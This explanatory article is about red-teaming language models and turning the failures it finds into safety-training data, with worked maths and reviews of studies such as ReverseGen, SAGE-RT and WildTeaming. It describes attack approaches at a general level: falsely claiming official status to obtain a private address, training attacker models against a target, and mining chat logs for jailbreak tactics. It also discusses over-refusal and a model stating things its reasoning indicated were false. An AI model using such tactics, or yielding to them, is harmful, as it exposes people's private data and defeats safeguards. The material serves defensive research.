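# Red-Team Prompts as Training Data for AI Safety Alignment

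## Red teaming, safety training and offline data

Red teaming a language model means attacking it with written inputs to find out where it misbehaves. The attackers may be people or other language models. Developers count the failures to learn how safe the model is. They also pair each input that caused a failure with the response the model should have given, and train on these pairs. This is part of safety training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend where misbehaviour would hurt someone.

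Suppose an assistant refuses to give a stranger a private person's home address, but gives it when the stranger claims to be a government official, which the assistant cannot check. A developer who discovers this has learned about a flaw in the model and can use the example to help correct it. The correction takes several steps, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how developers train models.

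### Training after pretraining

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. For example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers turn the base model into an assistant in post-training, mostly with three methods.

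In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model prompts together with finished responses, and adjust the parameters so that those responses become more probable. A model assigns a probability to a response one token at a time, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of the whole response as the product of these steps. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaged over the dataset, that sum is the loss that training drives down:

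$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ the $t$-th of its $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $D$ the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum covers only the response. Lambert explains that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. This is convenient for red-team data because the attack is in the prompt, so the loss never trains the model to write attacks.

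Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. Developers either train a reward model to score the better response higher and then train the language model to earn high scores, or train the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods give the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, these are scored, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score may come from a reward model or from a program, such as the unit tests and exact-match checks that Verma (2026) mentions in *What Broke & Why*. By 2026, according to Lambert, the leading models go through many rounds of post-training, and recipes vary widely between developers.

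SFT needs a red-team dataset with a good response to each prompt. Preference training also needs a worse response to each prompt. Reinforcement learning needs only the prompts, provided something can score the model's responses.

### Who does what in an attack

A red-team prompt is an input that a person or a model wrote to make a language model depart from its intended behaviour. Direct harmful prompts state the harmful request openly, while adversarial prompts reword or frame it to get past the model's safety training. For example, a plain request for a private person's address is a direct harmful prompt, and adding a claim to be an official makes it adversarial.

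The target model is the model under attack, which the developer will later train. If a model writes the prompts, it is called the attacker model. The judge, which may be a model, a simpler classifier or a person, decides whether the target's response is a failure. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which the attacker model receives a goal in plain language and writes an attack, the target model replies, and the judge compares the reply with a rubric for that goal. These terms refer to roles, and in one of the team's set-ups all three start from the same small model, Qwen3-8B.

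The usual summary of such an exercise is the attack success rate (ASR). With $N$ red-team prompts $x_i$, responses $y_i$, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i)$$

Some researchers calculate the success rate over harmful goals instead of prompts, which can give a very different result. If a red team tries ten prompts for each of 50 goals and exactly one prompt per goal works, the success rate is 10% by prompt and 100% by goal.

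The measured attack success rate also depends on the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges from the research literature on identical responses. For 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, one classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Some of that gap reflects different ideas of harm, but some of it is error. The classifier with the highest rate flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. Such errors make test results inaccurate, and in a dataset they also label good refusals as failures, which someone has to notice before a model is trained on "corrections" to them.

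### A test and a source of data

Red teaming can measure how often a model fails, and it can also produce training data in which each row pairs a prompt with a response worth learning from. The same exercise can serve both purposes, but developers have to keep the test prompts separate from the training prompts, because a model's good behaviour on a prompt it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will behave on any other. Developers also cannot estimate how often the model fails in general from a set that keeps only the prompts that made it fail, because its recorded failure rate on that set is 100% by construction.

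Offline synthesis means generating the training dataset before the training run and keeping it fixed throughout. In online adversarial training, an attacker keeps generating new attacks during the run, against the model as it changes. People, models or both may write an offline dataset. Zhao and colleagues regard one limitation of offline training as structural. Training on responses the model did not write does not directly correct it in the situations its own output later creates, so a failure that appears only partway through the model's own answer may remain after training.

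### From breaking classifiers to attacking assistants

The practice of breaking a system and using the failures to fix it came to language research from software security. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. The team trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers for messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and averaged 4.56 against the first classifier. The team retrained the classifier on 1,000 of these messages, let workers attack the new version, and repeated the process for three rounds. In the third round, workers averaged 1.6 points.

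To test whether any 3,000 extra examples would have helped as much, the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. On the adversarial test messages, the classifier trained with this ordinary extra data reached an F1 score of 41.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 100 as the best), while the one trained with the adversarial data reached 67.6. The adversarially trained classifier did slightly worse than the other on ordinary offensive messages, 83.7 against 88.0, and on the original Wikipedia comments it scored 78.0, down from the first classifier's 83.3.

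The gain was also narrower than it appears from the falling worker scores. When workers wrote replies inside a conversation, their average score against the best classifier rose again, to 2.89, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply. These results are old and describe a small classifier built on a 2018 model, but the same loop was later applied to systems that generate text.

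In Dinan and colleagues' work, a worker who fooled the classifier also supplied the correction, because the right label was always "offensive". When a model writes prose, however, knowing that a response is bad does not provide a good one.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic avoided the need for written model answers by collecting comparisons. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which produced a preference pair, although the less harmful response could still be harmful. The team trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to make the assistant safer, in one version by selecting the best of sixteen candidate responses and in another by reinforcement learning. The workers also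 rated each attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation, so the conversations that supplied training data also tested the assistant. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

The team released 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers and acknowledged the data's flaws. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Some workers, who were paid per task, filled in a template over and over. Reviewers who reread a sample agreed poorly on what counted as success, with a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, and the researchers' own informal attempts turned up a type of attack that the released data lacks. The documentation therefore warns users not to treat the set as comprehensive. The success rates were measured on models from 2022 and can't be used to judge current ones, but anyone collecting such data today can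 still run into uneven contributions and missing kinds of attack.

*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating red teaming as data synthesis from the start, instead of a search for single prompts that work. The method inverts Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles. Fang and colleagues wrote principles of harmfulness, took 30,000 harm-seeking prompts, and had a model revise its responses over four rounds to make them more harmful. They intend the resulting collection of toxic responses for stress-testing safeguards. A developer who wanted to fine-tune an assistant on it would still need a good response to every prompt. Even so, the change of aim seems right, because someone building a dataset has to consider what other examples it should contain instead of stopping at the first prompt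 that works.

### One failure, from discovery to training row

An assistant could plausibly give an address to someone who claims to be an official. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks in their data that sought personal information, and they include a conversation in which the assistant gives a name and a street address.

In the first stage, discovery, a red-teamer asks for the address outright and the target refuses. The red-teamer then adds the claim to hold an official position, and the target answers. Recording both attempts is useful because together they suggest that the claim made the difference.

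The judge then has to rule on the response, which is harder than it looks. Ganguli and colleagues checked the address in their conversation and found that the model had made it up. Wan and colleagues distinguish judging whether the model did what the request asked from judging whether the output could cause harm. The response did not do what was asked, because the address was not real, but it is arguable whether it could cause harm. For training purposes there is good reason to count it as harmful, since the same behaviour in a model with a search tool could produce a real address.

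This conversation is one failure instance. The developer next tries to identify the failure mode, which is the class of inputs on which the model misbehaves for the same reason. Here the model might be accepting an unverified claim of authority as permission to disclose private information. That is a guess about the cause. If the developer guessed instead that the model gives way to any second request, the example would need different companion rows.

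A person or model then writes the response that the target should have given. In it, the assistant declines to provide the address, explains that it cannot confirm who is asking, and points to the formal channels open to an official with a legitimate need. Finally, the developer substitutes fictitious details so that the row does not expose a real person. Ganguli and colleagues ran a pattern filter over their data before release to remove anything that looked like personal information.

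| Part of the row | Content in the address case | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request with the claim of office, about a fictitious person | All three methods |
| Good response | A refusal to disclose, with the reason and a legitimate route | The text to imitate in SFT; the better half of a preference pair |
| Bad response | The target's original answer, with the address replaced | The worse half of a preference pair |
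| Labels | The failure mode, the judge, and the origin of the prompt | None directly; for sorting and checking the dataset |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes the loss on the tokens of the good response. If the target model reads the user's claim to be an official and gives the refusal's first token a probability of only 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss, and the update makes it more probable. This example covers only one kind of official and one kind of private fact. The dataset also needs examples with other claims and other facts, as well as requests that the assistant should simply answer, such as one for the address of the town hall.

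## The argument for training on a model's failures

Finding the address failure took a red-teamer two tries and a good guess. A developer could save that effort by waiting for failures to turn up in ordinary use, or by writing safe example conversations without checking whether the model needs them. The argument for going out and looking for failures has four premises:

1. Failures are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample of it contains few of them.
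2. Examples that the model already handles well teach it little.
3. Adversarial search produces prompts on which the model fails much more often.
4. Correcting the failures that the search found also corrects similar ones that it missed.

Researchers have measured how rare failures are and how much searching for them increases their density. It is harder to measure whether correcting one failure also fixes similar ones. The argument depends on this happening, because users will almost never type the exact prompts in the dataset.

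### How often models fail in ordinary use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking on about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from March 2026. A judge model labelled one response in each conversation. Per 100,000 responses, 3.7 contained unsafe help with self-harm or suicide and 110.2 contained disallowed sexual content. The rates for nine other categories of disallowed content fell between these two. At these rates, collecting 1,000 failures in one category would take about 0.9 million responses for sexual content and 27 million for self-harm.

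Some failures are much more common. GPT-5.4 presented as true something that its reasoning indicated was false in 322.3 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 310. Ordinary traffic is a good source of training data for a failure this common. The sample excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files, where the rates may differ.

The rarest failures may not appear in a sample at all. For a failure with rate $p$, a sample needs about $3/p$ conversations to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the lowest rate meeting this standard with 100,000 conversations is roughly 0.003%. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain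 in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can therefore behave safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests after release.

A company with hundreds of millions of users has enough traffic to find quite rare failures, but it would have to run a judge over all of it, and it would find each failure only after a user had encountered it. An unreleased model has no traffic. Williams and colleagues get around this by replaying recorded conversations up to a user's message and having the new model write the next response, but failures in these replays are about as rare as in ordinary use.

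### What a model learns from an example it already handles

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns little from examples it already handles well because they produce small gradients. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.001 for a token with probability 0.999. Reinforcement learning can have the same property. Some methods compare each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so a prompt provides no training signal when all its responses score equally well.

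However, training on a prompt can still change a model that already passes the judge's check on it. The model may refuse safely but assign a low probability to the dataset's refusal because it would have worded its own differently. SFT then pushes the model toward the dataset's wording, whether or not that wording is better. Training on examples that the model handles well can also keep the rest of the training from eroding that behavior. So "teaches little" is true of a response that the model would have written anyway, but less clearly true of every prompt that it passes.

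### What search does to the numbers

If a model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, collecting 1,000 failures takes 10 million prompts. If 30% of adversarial prompts make it fail, collecting the same number takes about 3,300. Red-teaming is therefore more efficient as long as producing and judging an adversarial prompt takes less than 3,000 times the work of collecting and judging an ordinary one.

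A higher density also makes the judge's mistakes less damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one good response in 1,000. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms over 10 million ordinary prompts, alongside the 1,000 real failures, so ten of every eleven flagged responses would be fine. It would raise only two or three false alarms over 3,300 adversarial prompts. Real judges probably make more errors on adversarial prompts, which would reduce this advantage, but most of it would remain even if the error rate were several times higher.

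OpenAI keeps a set of production prompts that previously provoked failures, and Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's results on them. Comparing these results with failure rates in ordinary use gives a rough idea of how much more often such prompts provoke failures.

| Category | Failures per 100,000 ordinary responses | Failure rate on prompts that provoked failures before | Approximate ratio |
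|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% | 350 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | 330 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 |

A prompt is adversarial only relative to a particular model, so a set of prompts that causes many failures in one version can cause none in the next. GPT-5.2 still failed on 7.7% of the old prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 failed on none of them, but it kept failing in ordinary use at almost the same rate as before.

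The calculation also doesn't account for how different the failures are. A thousand attacks from one template count as a thousand failures, even if they all teach the model the same thing.

### When reweighting can correct the skew

Red-team data is a deliberately distorted sample. Let $P$ be the distribution of prompts in ordinary use, $Q$ the distribution of prompts that the red team produces, and $\ell(x)$ the model's loss on prompt $x$. In principle, a developer can recover the average loss in ordinary use from red-team data alone by weighting each prompt:

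$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(x)] = \sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reviews the many uses of this identity. The identity holds only if $Q(x) > 0$ wherever $P(x)\,\ell(x) > 0$. If the red team never produces a certain kind of prompt, the right-hand side has no term for it.

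Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains a false claim that the user is an official, and another one in 10,000 is a request for private information in a language that nobody on the red team speaks. The model fails on both kinds and on nothing else. If a failure has loss 1 and any other response has loss 0, the true average loss is 0.0002. The red team's prompts are 30% false claims and 70% harmless requests. To match ordinary use, each false claim gets a weight of 0.0001/0.3, or 1/3,000, so the weighted average loss is 0.0001. This estimate leaves out half of the failures, and a larger sample from the same red team would not include them.

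Having the red team produce such prompts very rarely hardly helps. If one red-team prompt in a million is in the other language, the identity holds again, with a weight of 100 for that prompt. But only about one in 300 samples of 3,300 prompts would contain one, and in that sample the estimate would jump to about 0.03, some 150 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but nearly every individual sample gives a wrong one. Kimura and Hino describe a common remedy, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

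In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often transformers of one, two and four layers would output a chosen token, using tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked its estimates against the true frequencies, which they obtained from about 4.3 billion runs. Searching for inputs that triggered the token and then reweighting them gave better estimates than random sampling, but this method fails if the search finds no such input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem for the rarest outputs, where the estimates often collapse to zero.

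Wu and Hilton could calculate the weights because they specified the input distribution. Nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given paragraph, so a red team can't do the same for real prompts. The problem is easier if the prompt is fixed and only the response varies, because the probability of each response can be computed from the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 weighted samples per harmful request in that setting and came close to estimates that otherwise took 10,000.

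Williams and colleagues tried a cruder correction. For each category, they fitted a curve relating earlier models' failures on the old adversarial prompts to their failures in ordinary use, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curve predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the old prompts, so they gave almost no indication of the failures that remained.

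Estimating a failure rate and training a model are different uses of the data. A developer who trains on red-team data without weighting the examples minimises the loss under $Q$. In the example, this makes each false claim of office count 3,000 times as much as it would in ordinary traffic. The developer may want this, because some rare failures do great harm and, as Wu and Hilton point out, rare inputs can become much more common when someone chooses them on purpose. But the model may get worse at ordinary requests, which now count for less.

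Weighting the training loss may not change much either. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded over repeated passes through the data if the network could fit all of it. A small student-style replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same. Both studies used classifiers, and safety fine-tuning may make only one pass through the data, so weights could matter more there. But weighting can't make up for prompts that are missing from the dataset.

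### Earlier tests on questions and inferences

The best controlled experiments on adversarial data come from 2021 and use models that select or classify text instead of writing it. Those models are now outdated, but the experiments compare adversarial data with ordinary data more carefully than most safety work does.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about the same Wikipedia passages under different conditions. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote with no model present. In the BERT experiment, the team built three training sets of 11,330 questions each: one with only questions that had fooled BERT, one with a random sample of the bonus-seeking workers' questions, and one with questions from the workers without a model.

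After training on questions that had fooled BERT, the related model RoBERTa answered roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more questions exactly right on three adversarial tests than it did after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points on six of those nine.

Training on a random selection of the bonus-seeking workers' questions also usually worked better than training on only successful attacks. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, BERT scored 42.6 after training on successful attacks, 51.9 with the random selection and 56.4 with ordinary questions. This counts against the premise that examples a model already handles teach it little. Filtering for failures probably lowered scores because it changed what the questions were about. Of 1,130 held-out ordinary questions, 148 began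 with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. Adding the adversarial questions to the 23,100 that the models had originally trained on reduced the disadvantage.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked whether one round of data collection was too few. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not, and a model had to classify them. The team ran 20 rounds of 550 sentences under three conditions: no model to fool, a fixed model to fool, and a model to fool that the team retrained after every round. They tested the resulting models on about 980 sentences that researchers had written without trying to fool any model.

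Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It had fewer usable training examples, 6,911 compared with 7,684, but each cost about twice as much to collect. The adversarial sentences were more varied and had fewer superficial clues to the right answer. On two outside test sets, however, the models performed about equally well whatever data they had trained on.

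The benefit that Wallace and colleagues found was on new sentences about the same ten passages. The two studies suggest that adversarial data works well for inputs similar to those collected, given enough rounds, but may do nothing or some harm for less similar inputs. Similarly, the adversarially trained classifier of Dinan and colleagues improved on attacks but got worse on its original Wikipedia comments. This is less discouraging for safety than for reading comprehension, because attackers choose their inputs and good performance under attack is much of what the developer wants. It is still unclear how similar a new attack must be to the training data for the training to help.

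### ReverseGen, a search that learns from failures

In these studies, people searched for the failures. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, train an attacker model to do it. Their method, ReverseGen, has four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** The team took 6,277 harmful instructions from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and used SFT to teach the attacker to read three instructions and write a fourth. At this point the attacker produces text on the right topic, with no knowledge of what the target gets wrong.
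2. **Feedback from the target.** The attacker writes a large number of instructions, a program removes near-duplicates, and the target responds to the rest. A judge model, Llama Guard 2, labels each response safe or unsafe. An instruction that led to an unsafe response becomes $x^+$, and one that led to a safe response becomes $x^-$.
3. **Preference training of the attacker.** The team pairs each $x^+$ with an $x^-$ and trains the attacker to prefer the instruction that made the target fail. It then repeats the feedback and the preference training, for three rounds in all.
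4. **Retraining of the target.** The finished attacker writes a new batch, and the team keeps the instructions on which the target fails. It asks the target for a safe response by putting a hint in front of each instruction, and uses a stock refusal if that doesn't work. SFT then trains the target on these pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary helpful data so that it does not become less useful.

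The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Here the pairs contain prompts instead of responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,x^+,x^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{M_{\text{att}}(x^+\mid z)}{M_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid z)} - \beta \log\frac{M_{\text{att}}(x^-\mid z)}{M_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid z)}\right)\right]$$

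Here $M_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker, $M_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round, $z$ is the prompt with three example instructions, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss ties the attacker to the frozen copy. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If the attacker then doubles the probability of $x^+$ and halves that of $x^-$, the loss falls to about 0.626.

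Li and colleagues tested two attackers against two targets, all small open models from 2023. The attack success rates were:

| Target | Attacker | Warm-up only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | OpenLLaMA-3B | 6.68% | 19.76% | 32.83% | 56.73% |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 5.36% | 22.58% | 76.76% | 87.77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.47% | 0.66% | 2.35% | 10.44% |
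| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B | 0.47% | 0.66% | 2.07% | 8.47% |

This is good evidence that search raises the share of prompts that cause failures. Three rounds multiplied the success rate by 8 to 22, and attackers no larger than the target were enough, although the instructions' novelty score fell sharply in one pairing. The warm-up column is the fairest baseline. The paper also reports a success rate of 0.05% for the original human instructions against Vicuna, but elsewhere it reports 5.36% on held-out instructions from the same source, so the lower figure may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage.

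For the retraining step, the team ran each attacker on 10,000 prompts. Against Vicuna, the smaller attacker produced 2,994 failures and the larger one produced 8,890. The smaller attacker's success rate happens to match the 30% in the calculation above.

### How much the targeting added

To find out what the preference training contributed, Li and colleagues also retrained Vicuna on data from attackers that had only been through warm-up. They call this version "without failure induction", shortened here to "untargeted". They tested Vicuna on held-out HH-RLHF instructions and on two outside sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

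Vicuna's failure rate, averaged over the three tests, was 10.94% before retraining. With the smaller attacker, untargeted data reduced it to 2.19% and targeted data to 0.84%. With the larger attacker, the paper reports averages of 2.17% for untargeted data and 0.66% for targeted data. But the three untargeted results for the larger attacker average 2.95%, so either the reported average or one of the results is wrong. By the reported averages, untargeted data achieved 85% to 87% of the reduction that targeted data did. If 2.95% is correct, the share for the larger attacker is 78%.

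The averages also give each test equal weight, although the tests differ greatly in size. The HH-RLHF test has 1,063 instructions. AdvBench has 520 and MaliciousInstruct has 100, which fits the reported percentages. Converting the percentages into numbers of failures gives a different impression:

| Training data for Vicuna-7B | HH-RLHF (1,063) | AdvBench (520) | MaliciousInstruct (100) | Total |
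|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 18 | 24 | 99 |
| Untargeted, smaller attacker | 15 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| Targeted, smaller attacker | 23 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Untargeted, larger attacker | 22 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Targeted, larger attacker | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

With the smaller attacker, targeting made no difference to the total. Targeting did better on the outside tests and worse on HH-RLHF, perhaps because the untargeted attacker stayed closer to the HH-RLHF instructions it had learned from. Much of the advantage in the averages comes from four to six requests in MaliciousInstruct. If the two kinds of data were equally good, a split of four failures to none would occur about one time in eight, and six to none about one time in 32.

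According to the paper, the team ran 10,000 prompts through each method and kept only the instructions that made the target fail. The untargeted dataset would then also consist of failures. The paper does not give its size, but at the warm-up success rates it would have been roughly 500 to 700 rows, compared with 2,994 and 8,890 for the other two datasets. In that case, the experiment compares a small set of failures with a large one, and the small set produced most of the improvement. It doesn't test whether failures make better training data than prompts the model already handles.

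ReverseGen's other two applications do include comparisons of targeted and untargeted data at equal size. In one, the team trained Vicuna to express uncertainty on multiple-choice questions to which it gave inconsistent answers, and measured how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Targeted data scored higher than untargeted data with both 2,448 generated questions (0.703 against 0.685) and 10,000 (0.763 against 0.729), but 10,000 untargeted questions beat 2,448 targeted ones. In the other application, grade-school mathematics, untargeted data scored half a point higher on one test (81.44 against 80.93) and targeted data scored 0.3 points higher on a harder version of it.

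On this evidence, the clearest benefit of a directed search is that it finds more failures per attempt. There is little evidence that each row is also more useful for training than a row from an undirected search on the same topic. For a model that fails as often as Vicuna did, a developer might get most of the improvement from a few hundred on-topic failures. But when a model almost never fails, an undirected search finds very little to train on. The warmed-up attackers, for example, succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat less than once in 200 attempts.

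### Whether corrections spread

Vicuna's improvement on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct shows that its training carried over to requests outside the training data. But those tests mostly contain direct harmful prompts, and Vicuna already refused most of them, so they offer little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of adversarial prompts. Wu and Hilton cite earlier work in which training against one search method generally transferred weakly to others.

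How far a red-team dataset can reduce a model's failure rate depends on two unknown quantities, the share of ordinary failures that come from failure modes in the dataset and the fraction of those failures that training removes. Suppose a model fails on 10 in 100,000 ordinary prompts, the dataset represents the modes behind 60% of those failures, and training removes 90% of the failures in those modes. The rate would fall by 54%, to 4.6 in 100,000. If training fixed only the exact prompts in the dataset, the rate would barely change, however many failures the red team had collected.

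## How red-team prompts are produced

The way a dataset's prompts were made largely determines which failure modes it represents. A red-team prompt has a topic, which is what it asks for, and an approach, which is how it asks. In the address case, the topic is private information and the approach is falsely claiming to hold an official position. Some production methods vary the topic a lot but the approach very little, and others do the reverse. Each method tends to miss failures that would show up if it varied the other part more.

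### Expanding a list of harms

The most direct method is to list harmful topics and have a model write prompts about each one. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, described an early version at Google. A model proposed topics, text formats and demographic groups, a person chose among them, and a template combined the choices into requests. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, criticise the results as repetitive, with many requests opening in the same way. Their own pipeline, built at the company Enkrypt AI, puts more text between the topic and the prompt:

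1. A model expands a published taxonomy of 32 kinds of harm into about 300 narrower topics.
2. For each topic, the model writes instructions for blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts. An "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual safety training, writes the texts.
3. Another model turns each text into nine types of request, from direct questions to requests framed as stories or programming tasks.
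4. The uncensored model answers each request and a safety-trained model refuses it, which gives a preference pair.

The second step is included because a topic label suggests only the obvious questions. An article on identity theft, for example, mentions stages and tools that are not on the list, and each can become a request.

The pipeline produced 51,000 pairs on about 1,500 topics. Much of that size probably comes from reusing each topic in many prompts. The team evaluated 279 narrow topics, and combining each with five instructions, four text formats and nine request types would give 50,220 prompts.

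Kumar and colleagues report that at least one prompt worked against GPT-4o in each of 32 sub-categories, which they count as a 100% success rate. Of the 3,024 individual prompts, 325 (10.7%) worked. Across the ten models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, between 2.3% and 32.4% of prompts worked. There were about 95 prompts per sub-category, so even a 2.3% rate, spread evenly, would give at least one success in 89% of sub-categories. Llama-3-8B, the model with that rate, had a reported success rate of 91%.

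Most of the prompts fail because the pipeline never tests them on a target model to filter out the weak ones. Some are harmless. The generated topics include smoking cessation, self-harm support groups and the non-proliferation of biological weapons, and one sample prompt is about how women living under strict religious law can get contraception. A developer who paired all of these prompts with refusals would train the model to over-refuse. The data can still be useful. *Efficacy of the SAGE-RT Dataset for Model Safety Alignment* reports better safety results than with older datasets, using a fraction of the data.

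### Mining chat logs for approaches

Chatbot users try many approaches that a researcher might not think of, and public chat logs record them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) collected and recombined these approaches.

For the mining stage, the researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public logs, LMSYS-1M and WildChat. They gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the 16,854 that led to a harmful response. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, or ways of wording and framing a request. GPT-4 then went through every prompt, separated the plain request from its disguise, and listed the tactics, with a definition for each new one. This gave 105,438 mentions, about six per prompt. Many described the same tactic under different names, so the researchers grouped them by the similarity of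 their definitions into 5,688 clusters.

LMSYS-1M contained 2,526 clusters of tactics and WildChat 3,903, but only 741 appeared in both. If the two logs were independent samples of the same population of tactics, this overlap would imply about 13,000 tactics in all (2,526 × 3,903 / 741). The estimate is crude because GPT-4 may have defined one tactic in several ways that ended up in separate clusters. Still, a third log would probably add many more tactics.

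In the composition stage, an attacker model receives a direct harmful prompt and a random selection of tactics, and uses the tactics to rewrite the prompt. A rewritten request for a private address might drift off topic and ask how officials prove their identity, or become harmless by asking for a public office address. One classifier therefore rejects off-topic rewrites, another rejects those that are no longer risky, and the attacker model tries again after a rejection. Against Vicuna-7B, the success rate stayed at 95.1% with the two filters, while the average number of attempts needed fell from 3.64 to 2.46.

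Jiang and colleagues compared their method, WildTeaming, with PAIR, in which a model keeps revising one attack in response to the target's replies. Against Vicuna-7B, both methods found at least one successful attack for 93% to 94% of harmful requests. The team also asked each method for several dissimilar attacks per request, with 30 tries. Averaged over goals of one to five attacks, WildTeaming succeeded 88.1% of the time and PAIR 59.5%. The second comparison matters more for building a dataset, as the team did with WildJailbreak.

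The topics come from the direct harmful prompts the developer supplies, so mining adds no new topics. The tactics come from single messages that people typed into chatbots by 2024, so they don't include attacks that build up over several turns or reach an AI agent through a file or web page.

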